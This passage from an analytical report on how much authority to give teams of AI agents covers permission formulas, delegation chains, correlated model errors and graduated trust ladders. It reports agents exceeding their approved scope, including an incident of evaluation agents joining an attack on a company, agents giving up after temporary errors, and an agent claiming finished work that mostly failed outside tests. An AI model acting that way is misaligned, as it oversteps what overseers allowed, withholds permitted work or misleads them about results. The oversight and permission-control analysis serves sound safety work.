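| GPT-5.2 | 66.9%, 16.0% | 68.2%, 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9%, 7.9% | 23.3%, 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0%, 12.9% | 53.9%, 2.0% |

The combination reduced the use of powerful tools for all eight models, and for most it reduced task completion only slightly or not at all. Llama was the exception, because after an error it often called tools that did not exist. Labels alone were less useful. In four models, they mainly led the agent to try each ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

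Claude Sonnet's results show why a company needs to measure both completion and the use of powerful tools. Claude Sonnet seldom used a powerful tool and was among the best of these models on restraint, but it was the worst on completion because it usually stopped after the temporary errors and reported that it had failed.

Both studies measured harm by the use of unnecessary tools, not by actual damage. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B chose a powerful tool too early in 56% of tasks when Yang and colleagues tested it, but in only 13% when Parkinson and colleagues did.

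In real work, users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases where an agent given a harmless request, such as tidying up a folder, finishes the job but also does things the user never approved. If a test states the permitted scope in the request, it measures whether the agent can follow a list, not whether it can work out the limits itself. A company that tests its agents only with such requests may overestimate their restraint.

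Agents have also exceeded their scope outside simulations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July, during a security evaluation in which they should have been working in isolation. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The July incident suggests that a company should test the barriers around its agents as carefully as the agents themselves, since these agents were less isolated than their operators believed.

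### Setting the width by the risk of each action

An engineer can give an agent wider permission for some tasks than for others. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest standing permissions for routine work where failure would do little harm and the effects are easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they recommend granting access only when the task needs it and removing it when the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. They have not tested the framework.

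Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) turn similar considerations into a formula in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of research on agent security. An action's risk, *R*, is the largest of three scores: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far damage could spread. Its trust score, *T*, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the reliability of the information the agent is acting on and one for the tool it wants to use. If *T*/*R* is high, the agent acts; if moderate, a person decides; and if low, the software blocks the action.

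In an invented example, the billing team's information scores 0.9 and its tools 0.8, so *T* is 0.72. The agent may act alone when the ratio is 1.5 or more, and the software blocks any action with a ratio below 1. A branch is the separate copy a coder works on before a merge.

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Spread | *R* | *T*/*R* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a branch | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | Agent acts |
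| Merge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | Person decides |
| Deploy to all customers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Software blocks it |

Using the largest score instead of the average keeps two low scores from offsetting a high one. Reading a customer's bank details, for example, might score 0.9 for confidentiality and 0.1 for each of the other two. Averaging the scores would give a risk of 0.37 and a ratio of 1.96, so the agent could read the details without asking. Using the largest score lowers the ratio to 0.8, and the software blocks the action. Because trust can't exceed 1, no agent in this example can take an action with a risk above 0.67 on its own, however reliable its information.

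The width of an agent's permission also depends on where a request comes from. If the fault report arrives in an email from an unknown sender, the score for information might fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and *T* to 0.32. The ratio for editing a branch would then be 1.6, so a coder could still do that, but the ratio for merging would fall to 0.64 and the software would block the merge.

Under this rule, reducing a risk lowers *R* only if that risk is the largest. If the release agent deploys to only 1% of customers, the spread might fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but *R* stays at 0.9 because nobody can unsend a wrong invoice. The earlier middle grant allowed this limited deployment, but the formula blocks it. Suppose the program also holds each new invoice for a day so that the engineer can cancel it. Irreversibility might then fall to 0.3, the ratio would rise to 2.4, and the release agent could deploy to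 the 1% on its own. Changing the work in this way can be better than arguing about how much permission to grant.

Shi and colleagues deliberately leave the probability of harm out of *R*, so a rare disaster counts as much as a likely one of the same size. The formula also gives a 0.5 for confidentiality the same weight as a 0.5 for spread, and somebody has to judge whether the two are equally serious. They illustrate the formula with two worked cases but don't measure how many useful actions it would block. In one case, the ratio is only 0.027, and the system asks the user for confirmation even though their own rule would block the action.

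### Does asking a person help?

Requiring an agent to ask for permission is useful only if the person refuses the right requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action, others had a language model review the actions, and a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

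Advance rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model's review. The 35 people who wrote rules let through 148 of 245 excessive actions (about 60%). They had personally approved 133 of these, because 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask first. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three arrangements. Advance rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

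The participants had a good reason to choose "ask" so often. Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that the task required, so a "never" rule would have blocked good actions along with bad ones. A narrower rule, such as "spend up to $20 with this supplier", could have settled more cases in advance, but the experiment did not offer one. The billing team's engineer would know more about the work than these participants did, and so might refuse more of the wrong requests.

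### How access can grow as agents delegate

So far, each agent has received its permissions directly from a person. In a delegation chain, an orchestrator passes work and access to other agents, which may pass them on again. If a coder receives the planner's password because that is the quickest way to share one file, the coder can also merge. So can any helper that the coder starts and gives the password to, although the engineer never decided that either agent should be able to merge.

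Access can also grow because its conditions get lost. Bucci and Lu point out that a technical credential often includes only part of the original agreement. An engineer may allow a deployment to 1% of customers until Friday, but the next system may receive only the word "deploy". They want systems to pass on the terms with the permission. Otherwise, the receiving system needs another way to find them.

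Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem across whole organisations. Suppose the tester can read customer records but can't send messages outside the company, while another agent can send messages but can't read the records. If the two can talk to each other, they can together send the records to outsiders. Checking each agent's permissions separately would not reveal this risk.

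Software can prevent much of this growth if permissions only shrink along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should issue each sub-agent a new, narrower permission instead of passing on its own. A planner could then grant a coder only what the planner itself may do, and the coder could grant only what it received from the planner. The limits can cover operations as well as files, so a coder might be allowed to read certain rows of a table but not change them.

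This rule is not enough for money or computing time. If the planner has a daily limit of $100 and gives each of five coders a limit of $100, no coder has more than the planner, but together they can spend $500. To stay within the planner's limit, the planner and coders must all draw on the same $100.

Chains also need rules on which agents may grant which permissions. Tomašev and colleagues call these meta-permissions and argue for them because an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging whether another agent can do it safely. Such rules also limit how many agents hold a permission. If the planner starts three coders, each coder starts three helpers and each helper starts three more, 40 agents hold some access, including the planner. If each independently has a 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If only the planner may start agents,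 four hold access and the chance is about 4%.

An expiry date removes access that everyone has forgotten about, and revocation ends it sooner when something goes wrong. Bucci and Lu want the software to check a permission when the agent acts, and not only when it starts work, and to refuse if it can't complete the check. Even then, an action may already be under way when the engineer withdraws the permission. For the billing team, a chain with all of these limits could look like this:

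| | Planner | Coder | Coder's helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| May do | Edit and merge in the billing program | Edit the tax file on a branch | Read the tax file |
| May spend | $100 a day, including everything its coders spend | Up to $20 of the planner's $100 | Nothing |
| Access ends | On Friday | After the repair, or after three hours | After 30 minutes |
| May grant | Editing and reading | Reading | Nothing |

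Narrowing permissions at every step makes it more likely that an agent will lack one it needs. If each of three grants has a 10% chance of leaving out something necessary, about 27% of tasks will run into a missing permission. The coder can't give its helper a permission that the coder doesn't have. The team therefore needs a quick way to request missing permissions from whoever can grant them, or the agents may start sharing passwords again.

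## Which differences between people and AI agents change the lessons from human teams?

Research on human teams can guide an engineer only where the reason behind a result also applies to AI agents. Suppose a repair team improves after its manager lets it choose its own methods. A team of agents could gain in the same way if the repair team improved because its members know the faults better than the manager does. But if the members improved because they care more about work they control, the engineer can't count on the same gain.

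### Motivation and ownership

Part of the human gain in the meta-analysis by Ryu and colleagues came from team members getting on better. People also commit more to plans they made themselves. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compared participants who wrote their own goals with participants who received goals from a language model. The model's goals were clearer by an outside standard, but the participants who received them reported less ownership (an average of 4.19, compared with 6.22 for self-written goals) and less commitment (4.53, compared with 6.05). A manager may therefore be right to accept a slightly worse plan from the people who will carry it out, but an engineer has no comparable reason to accept a worse plan from a coding agent.

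Language models respond to motivational wording. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that discouraging descriptions of a task reliably reduced models' effort and performance. Encouraging descriptions had mixed effects across models, and any gains were larger for effort than for the quality of the result. In *Trust Over Fear* (2026), a debugging agent whose instructions expressed trust explored each possible fault in depth, while the ordinary version stopped once it had listed enough problems.

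These experiments varied the wording of the instructions, not who had the right to decide. An engineer could tell a coder "we trust your judgement" and still approve every merge. To test whether ownership affects effort, researchers could give identical coders the same files, tell only half of them that their choice is final, and count how many possible repairs each examines. Without such evidence, the engineer should assume that authority doesn't change an agent's effort. Under that assumption, delegation lost value in the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole.

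AI agents may share some human weaknesses without sharing the motives behind them. People often put in less effort as a group grows, because each feels less responsible. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models and found that, at about two peers, they shifted from reasoning independently to agreeing with the others. The peers were simulated, so the result shows how a model reacts to text about other agents, not how a live team behaves. If it holds in live teams, the engineer could prevent some of the harm by having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers.

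### Sanctions and reputation

A buyer who wastes the company's money may lose a bonus, a promotion or a job. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that companies can trust employees with wide authority partly because of such consequences, along with professional duties and supervision. Software can reproduce some of these controls. For example, a company can separate duties by requiring a second agent's approval. But an agent has no career or professional standing to protect. Shajari's point is an argument rather than an experimental result, although the difference in salaries and careers hardly needs testing.

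Agents may obey instructions without any threat of punishment, as the writers did in the experiment by Agachan and colleagues. The lack of sanctions matters more in cases the instructions don't cover. An employee who notices that a refund looks odd may stop for fear of being blamed later, but an engineer can't rely on that fear to make an agent careful.

The closest equivalent to pay is the reward a model receives in training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing rewards to how organisations motivate workers, and suggests spacing rewards through a long task, much as managers give regular feedback. But a company that rents a model usually doesn't control its training. It can shut down a release agent that sent wrong invoices, which prevents further errors but doesn't repay the customers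 or deter the next copy of the agent.

Fama and Jensen's case for separate approval and monitoring applies more strongly to AI teams because agents bear none of the financial result. Accountability has to stay with people, such as the engineer who granted the authority and the company that profits from it.

### Correlated errors

Asking several people for a judgement helps because they tend to make different mistakes, but different AI models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were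 both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On the first set of questions, the estimates of Kim, Garg and colleagues imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Upgrading every agent in a team may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones harder for another agent to catch.

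The 60% is a rate of agreement. To work out how much independent evidence a group provides, one needs *r*, the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same cases. Suppose each judgement has variance *v*. The average of *m* independent judgements has variance *v*/*m*, while the average of *n* judgements with correlation *r* has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

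*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For ten agents with *r* = 0.6, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did the same for ten open-weight models that compared answers to a prompt, and *SynthAVE* (2026) for 21 combinations of model and instructions that checked product labels. The largest panel, with 32 models, comes from Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*

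| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 human answers per question (Kohli) | About 0.08 to 0.16* | 4.0 to 5.8 |
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 10 models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | About 0.43 to 0.49* | 2.0 to 2.2 |

*Worked back from the effective number with the formula.

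The comparison probably overstates how independent people are. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

A correlation of 0.6 is at the high end of what researchers have measured. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.60 even though they come from different companies. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 for 13 judges, but these may include agreement on correct scores as well as shared errors. If the correlation were 0.2, ten agents would be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones.

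Unanimous agreement among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't tend to make the same errors. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On one test, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. Panels can still be worthwhile, since the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges.

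Choosing a panel's members well may help more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models. They replaced at most two members, which ranked in the top six for accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Because the best models had been duplicating one another, the effective number (measured here by how varied the panel's deviations from human answers were) rose by 25% to 56%, and the panels became slightly more accurate.

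A reviewer that shares the coder's model may add very little. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran two agents on the same model through 6,000 missions. One failed on 39% of them and the other on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of missions, but both failed on 36%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92 and makes the pair equivalent to 1.04 independent agents. The agents worked in sequence, so some of the correlation may come from the first passing faulty work to the second rather than from shared misjudgement. Using models from different vendors reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it.

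Shared errors also appear in code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that running several AI-written versions of a program and taking the majority result gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would allow. Combining versions from different models helped most. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers had separately written the same program. The agents' versions covered 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, but the same few families of bugs recurred. The human programs had shared faults too, so people and agents differ in how much their errors overlap.

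### Uneven ability and model updates

Extending trust from one task to another is riskier with an AI agent than with a person, because the agent may not even repeat its success on the same task. Managers often assume that an accountant who prepares a difficult tax return well can also copy a total correctly. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts but only 75.2% of them every time. This gap of 16.1 points was up from 10.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, because the newer model improved more at solving tasks at least once than at solving them every time. The gap also widened from 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

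These results show that one success is a poor basis for giving an agent wider authority. They don't prove that people are more consistent, because people did not attempt the tasks. Success on short tasks is also weak evidence of reliability on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer, so a coding agent that has completed a hundred ten-minute repairs may still be unfit for a ten-hour one.

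A model update can make an agent's past results misleading. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents preserve the information they receive without altering it and use it before it expires. GPT-5.1 used wrong values more often than GPT-5, making its pattern of failures more like that of the much older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 then recovered. But on one task with several resources, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5, passing all three attempts where GPT-5 had passed two.

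Employees can usually still do their old job after a training course, but an agent may make different mistakes after an update, even if its name and password stay the same. Shajari therefore argues that a company should not assume an agent keeps its authority after a relevant change to its model, instructions, tools or memory. A change in conditions can matter as much. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests in a calm market may need tighter limits when prices swing sharply.

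### Speed and number

Suppose a clerk applies a wrong rounding rule to 20 invoices an hour and a colleague notices after two hours. The company has to correct 40 invoices. An agent making the same mistake on 3,000 invoices an hour would get 6,000 wrong in that time. Someone would have to notice within 48 seconds to limit the number of wrong invoices to 40.

In real failures of this kind, agents sometimes repeat an action without stopping. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. The catalogue does not give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

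A simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues comes closer to one mistaken rule applied everywhere. Up to 20 firms screened the same applicants for the same job. Each firm chose a language model at random and interviewed its top 25%. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error. But applicants whom the models misjudge can't count on another firm to judge them differently.

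Because AI agents work faster, waiting for approval also takes up a larger share of their time. If a person takes 16 working hours to make a repair and then waits two hours for approval, the wait is 11% of the total time. If a coder agent makes the repair in ten minutes, the same wait is 92%. Slow monitors raised the prices that the procurement officers in Punjab paid, and that lesson may matter more for AI teams. The company can use automatic limits that need no person on duty. For instance, it could let the release agent issue 40 invoices under a new rule, then make it stop until a separate program has checked them.

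### Failures at ordinary teamwork

AI agents often forget what they have already done or fail to recognize when a job is finished, whereas studies of human autonomy usually take these basic teamwork abilities for granted. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven widely used systems for running agent teams, with 1,642 records in the latest version of the study. Experts read some of the records to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The table shows how the failures were distributed.

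| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a completed step (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%); checking it partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

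Agents withheld information in only 0.8% of the failures and ignored another agent in 1.9%. Withholding is a central problem in economic models of delegation, where the parties have different interests. These teams more often needed rules that few managers would write down for people, such as not repeating a finished step. Before giving such a team wider authority, an engineer may gain more by defining when the work is done and who checks it. Cemri and colleagues also improved results by redesigning teams, which supports their view that better models alone won't solve the problem.

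The counts come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and the mix may have changed since. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but its overall percentages match the original ones almost exactly, so they can't serve as a new count.

Newer models still have this problem. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests how computer-using agents handle conflicts with other agents. Claude Opus 5 passed 63.0% of the individual checks but only 25.2% of the complete tasks, slightly more than the 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 5's errors had been spread evenly, it would have completed only 10.8% of the tasks. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which is another reason not to judge an agent by its average score.

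The kinds of failure also depend on how the team shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private records. Some failures on the earlier list, such as losing a shared conversation, can't arise in these teams. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious, and new failures appear, such as never discovering that a team member could have done the job.

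Poor checking can make a team look more certain than it should. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team settled on a confident figure. In another case, criticism from the other agents led the team to drop a correct minority view.

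### What is easier with AI agents

Researchers can restart the same AI agents under a different arrangement at little cost. Agachan and colleagues ran 86 teams of five agents in about 5.9 hours, for an estimated $47.71. Repeating the design with people who each took part only once would require 430 participants. Researchers can therefore test directly whether wider authority improves results, although their findings may hold only for the models they tested.

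Copying also makes it easier to move knowledge to the agent making a decision, instead of moving the decision to the agent with the knowledge. When a coder has learned how old invoices round their totals, the engineer can copy that coder's whole working history to a second coder. Xian and colleagues note that newly created agents can share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organisations. Jensen and Meckling's case for delegating to whoever has the knowledge is weaker when knowledge is this easy to copy. But the recipient still has to find the relevant detail in a long record, and copying an agent also copies its mistakes.

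Software can also log every message and command, whereas a manager learns about most human decisions from reports. But a log is useful only if someone checks the actual results. Across 1,750 recorded runs in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one model submitted finished work every time, but its work passed an outside test in only 44% of cases.

### Should AI teams borrow from human organisations?

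Xian and colleagues argue that they should, because organisations have long had to divide work, control it and limit errors. They treat each principle as something to test. A principle *H* is useful if it improves the expected performance *R* of a system *S* over a baseline *H*₀ across a set of tasks:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)].

Xian and colleagues draw some of their proposals from organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organisations look constantly for possible failures and let experts overrule senior staff in a crisis. Xian and colleagues turn these habits into rules for coding agents. For example, an agent should run its code before committing a change, and several agents should examine the critical parts. They have not tested these proposals, and they say that an AI system can't simply adopt the structure of the organisation it imitates.

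*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) offers some direct support. On 25 tasks for agents that act in a physical setting, principles from human organisation theory improved teams' results without changing the workers or the language model. Hierarchies designed by human experts did best, followed by those designed by a language model, then the other methods. It is unclear whether the same principles would help in office work or programming.

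Lessons from human teams may not carry over to AI agents, because a familiar structure may work through a mechanism that agents lack. Agachan and colleagues tested a prediction based on a theory by Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam, which holds that equals drift towards vague, averaged positions, while a leader with a firm view makes the group more decisive but may end its search too early. In the experiment, agents hedged more under a manager than as equals, the reverse of the prediction. The theory assumes that people who accept a leader's view change their minds, whereas a language model may change only its text. An order to an agent assigns a task, but it also becomes part of the text from which the agent writes.

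Two further objections carry less weight. Dochkina prefers letting agents choose their own roles to designing a hierarchy for them, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of doing so. Wang and colleagues point out that organisation theory does not explain how to set up an AI team for a single task, which is a reason to adapt human principles rather than discard them.

Lessons about information, delay and dependence between tasks are the safest to apply to AI agents, because any team has to deal with all three. Lessons that depend on pride, fear or loyalty need new evidence from AI agents. The table applies this distinction to the main findings from human teams.

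| Human finding | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions improve when the person with the knowledge makes them | In part | The logic holds, but copying makes knowledge cheaper to move, and agents may misjudge what they know |
| Slow approval wastes the value of delegation | Yes, probably more strongly | Fast agents lose a larger share of their time waiting; no direct test |
| Linked teams coordinate badly when they plan separately | Largely | Tasks still depend on one another, but Cursor's agents were too cautious where human teams took excessive risks |
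| Someone other than the proposer should approve a decision | In part | Agents bear no losses, which strengthens the rule, but a reviewer with the same errors adds little |
| Several opinions are better than one | In part | Nine models can be worth about two independent judges (Kohli) |
| Members who trust one another check less | In part | Agents may not build up trust as people do, but they often check badly (Cemri and colleagues) |
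| Autonomy helps more when work is uncertain | In part | Local information still matters; an increase in effort is unproven |
| A good record earns wider authority | In part | The record covers similar tasks only, and an update can void it (*ContractBench*) |
| Authority increases initiative | Not to be assumed | Encouraging wording has mixed effects (*Motivation in Large Language Models*), and wording is not authority |
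| Autonomy helps because members get on better | No | There is no evidence of a comparable gain for agents |
| Fear for pay or reputation discourages bad decisions | No | Agents have neither to lose, so people remain accountable |

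## How can authority be widened in steps, and what evidence does each step need?

Teaching hospitals have to widen authority in steps, because trainee doctors must eventually treat patients alone but can't safely start that way. A supervisor decides how closely to watch a trainee separately for each kind of work, such as taking a patient's history. Medical educators call each kind of work an entrustable professional activity, an idea they associate with the researcher Olle ten Cate. *Academic Primer Series*, a guide to papers on medical training, defines entrustment as delegating responsibility for a task to a trainee under indirect supervision. In graduated delegation, an engineer similarly widens or narrows AI agents' authority in steps, according to evidence about their work.

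### What a supervising doctor certifies

*Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes competencies, which describe the learner, from entrustable activities, which describe the work. Clear communication is a competency, while taking a history is an activity that needs several competencies at once. Trusting a trainee to take histories does not imply trusting them to prescribe.

*Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes how supervisors rated medical students on 13 activities, using a five-level scale by Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate (2015). At level 1, the supervisor does not trust the student to do the activity at all. At level 2, the supervisor has to be in the room, and at level 3, the supervisor can be elsewhere but double-checks every finding. Level 4 falls between level 3 and level 5, at which the student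 can work unsupervised. Supervisors first had to state whether they had watched the student with patients and whether they felt able to judge. They then chose the level at which they would trust the student with the next patient, or answered "unable to evaluate", which counted as missing data.

A good description of an activity also sets limits. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* specifies what the activity excludes, what could go wrong if the trainee fails, what evidence should support the decision to grant permission, and when that permission expires. An engineer could record the same four things for each right given to an AI agent.

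Supervisors still adjust how much independence they give a trainee to the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student who takes a history from a 29-year-old with a cough. The supervisor might let the student do this alone, but reconsider if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain. Even highly trusted trainees can have help nearby. In *The development of a framework of entrustable professional activities*, educators in Ireland agreed that first-year doctors should reach level 4 in seven activities, with a supervisor "on-site and available, just in case".

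Medicine offers a useful way to structure these decisions but no tested cut-off. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports that there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task and hardly any clear boundaries between levels.

### Promotion by evidence and a signature

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out a similar ladder for AI agents, with a separate level for each skill. At the lowest level, the agent only observes. At the next, it drafts work in isolation, and a person reviews all of it. Its drafts then lead to real actions once a person approves them. At the top level, it acts alone while software monitors the results.

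To leave the observation level, an agent needs only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion has up to four conditions:

- people corrected a smaller share of the agent's latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier;
- that share is at or below a fixed limit;
- if the company has a validated scoring program, enough of the outputs reach its quality threshold;
- a person authorises the promotion.

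An agent is demoted automatically when the share of its outputs that are corrected rises above another limit, or when its tasks look too different from those it has handled before. The agent then has to meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation.

Suppose each batch contains 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. If people corrected 8, 6, 4 and 2 outputs in four successive batches, the share fell from 16% to 4%, and the engineer may promote the agent. But the first condition, a falling share, blocks an agent with a perfect record, because an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't improve on that. An agent with a steady 2% correction rate would pass or fail by luck. A low rate over a long period would be a better condition.

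Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per arrangement. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned a professional's materials into guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 when the system switched methods. The pilot did not promote or demote any agent, so the steps for widening authority remain untested.

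*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four levels of authority. In shadow mode, the agent drafts actions but doesn't carry them out. In assist mode, a person approves each action. At the third level, the agent acts alone while a person checks a sample of its actions, and at the fourth, it acts freely and is audited later. Only a person may raise an agent's level, but a program may lower it after a serious failure. Ordinary software outside the language model checks the level at the moment of action, so the agent can't get around the limit by arguing for an exception. This is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves open how results should normally move an agent between levels.

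### Quick to restrict, slow to restore

Restricting an agent needlessly usually causes some delay, while leaving authority with a failing agent can do much more harm. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence to restrict authority than to restore it. Restoring authority more slowly also stops an agent near a threshold from gaining and losing the same right every few minutes.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested one such rule. It combines three scores between 0 and 1, for trust (*T*), stability (*S*) and risk (*R*), into a measure of readiness:

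*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*.

An agent's readiness score determines which of six levels of authority it has, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. To rise one level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the next boundary in three consecutive readings. If its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, its authority drops immediately to the level that matches the new score.

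An agent with *T* = 0.8, *S* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.2 has a readiness of 0.60, which puts it at level 3. It needs three readings of at least 0.70 to reach level 4. If trust falls to 0.5 and risk rises to 0.5, readiness drops by 0.21 to 0.39, and the agent moves immediately to level 2. But if the same decline takes five readings, each drop is only about 0.04, which is too small to trigger the rule, so the agent stays at level 3.

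Shihab and colleagues ran the rule on 100 simulated histories in which readiness deteriorated for 20 intervals and then recovered. They compared it with fixed authority and with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive readings to either raise or lower authority. The table shows the average number of those 20 intervals in which each rule left the agent with more authority than its readiness supported.

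| Speed of the decline | Fixed authority | Symmetric rule | Quick to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 19.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 19.1 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Over 10 intervals | 17.9 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

The quick rule worked very well when failure was sudden, but when failure was gradual it lowered authority in only 4 of 300 runs. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to low readiness no matter how slowly it developed, but they have not tested this.

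After a sudden decline, the quick rule also began to restore authority sooner, after 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1. But this figure measures only the first step up, which is probably easier for a rule that has cut authority further. The quick rule also made a larger share of its increases while trust was below 0.60 (56%, compared with 48%). The simulation contained no real agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions.

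### Evidence that still applies

An agent may deserve less authority when the evidence behind its scores no longer applies to its work, even if the scores haven't changed. Shajari distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability. Suppose the billing team passed its tests on invoices in dollars, and the company then starts sending invoices in euros. The old results are still valid, but they don't apply to the new invoices.

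Shajari's system records which evidence supports each claim about an agent and which rights depend on that claim. When something changes, the system re-examines only the rights that the change could affect. It can narrow an agent's authority or widen it up to a limit that a person has set.

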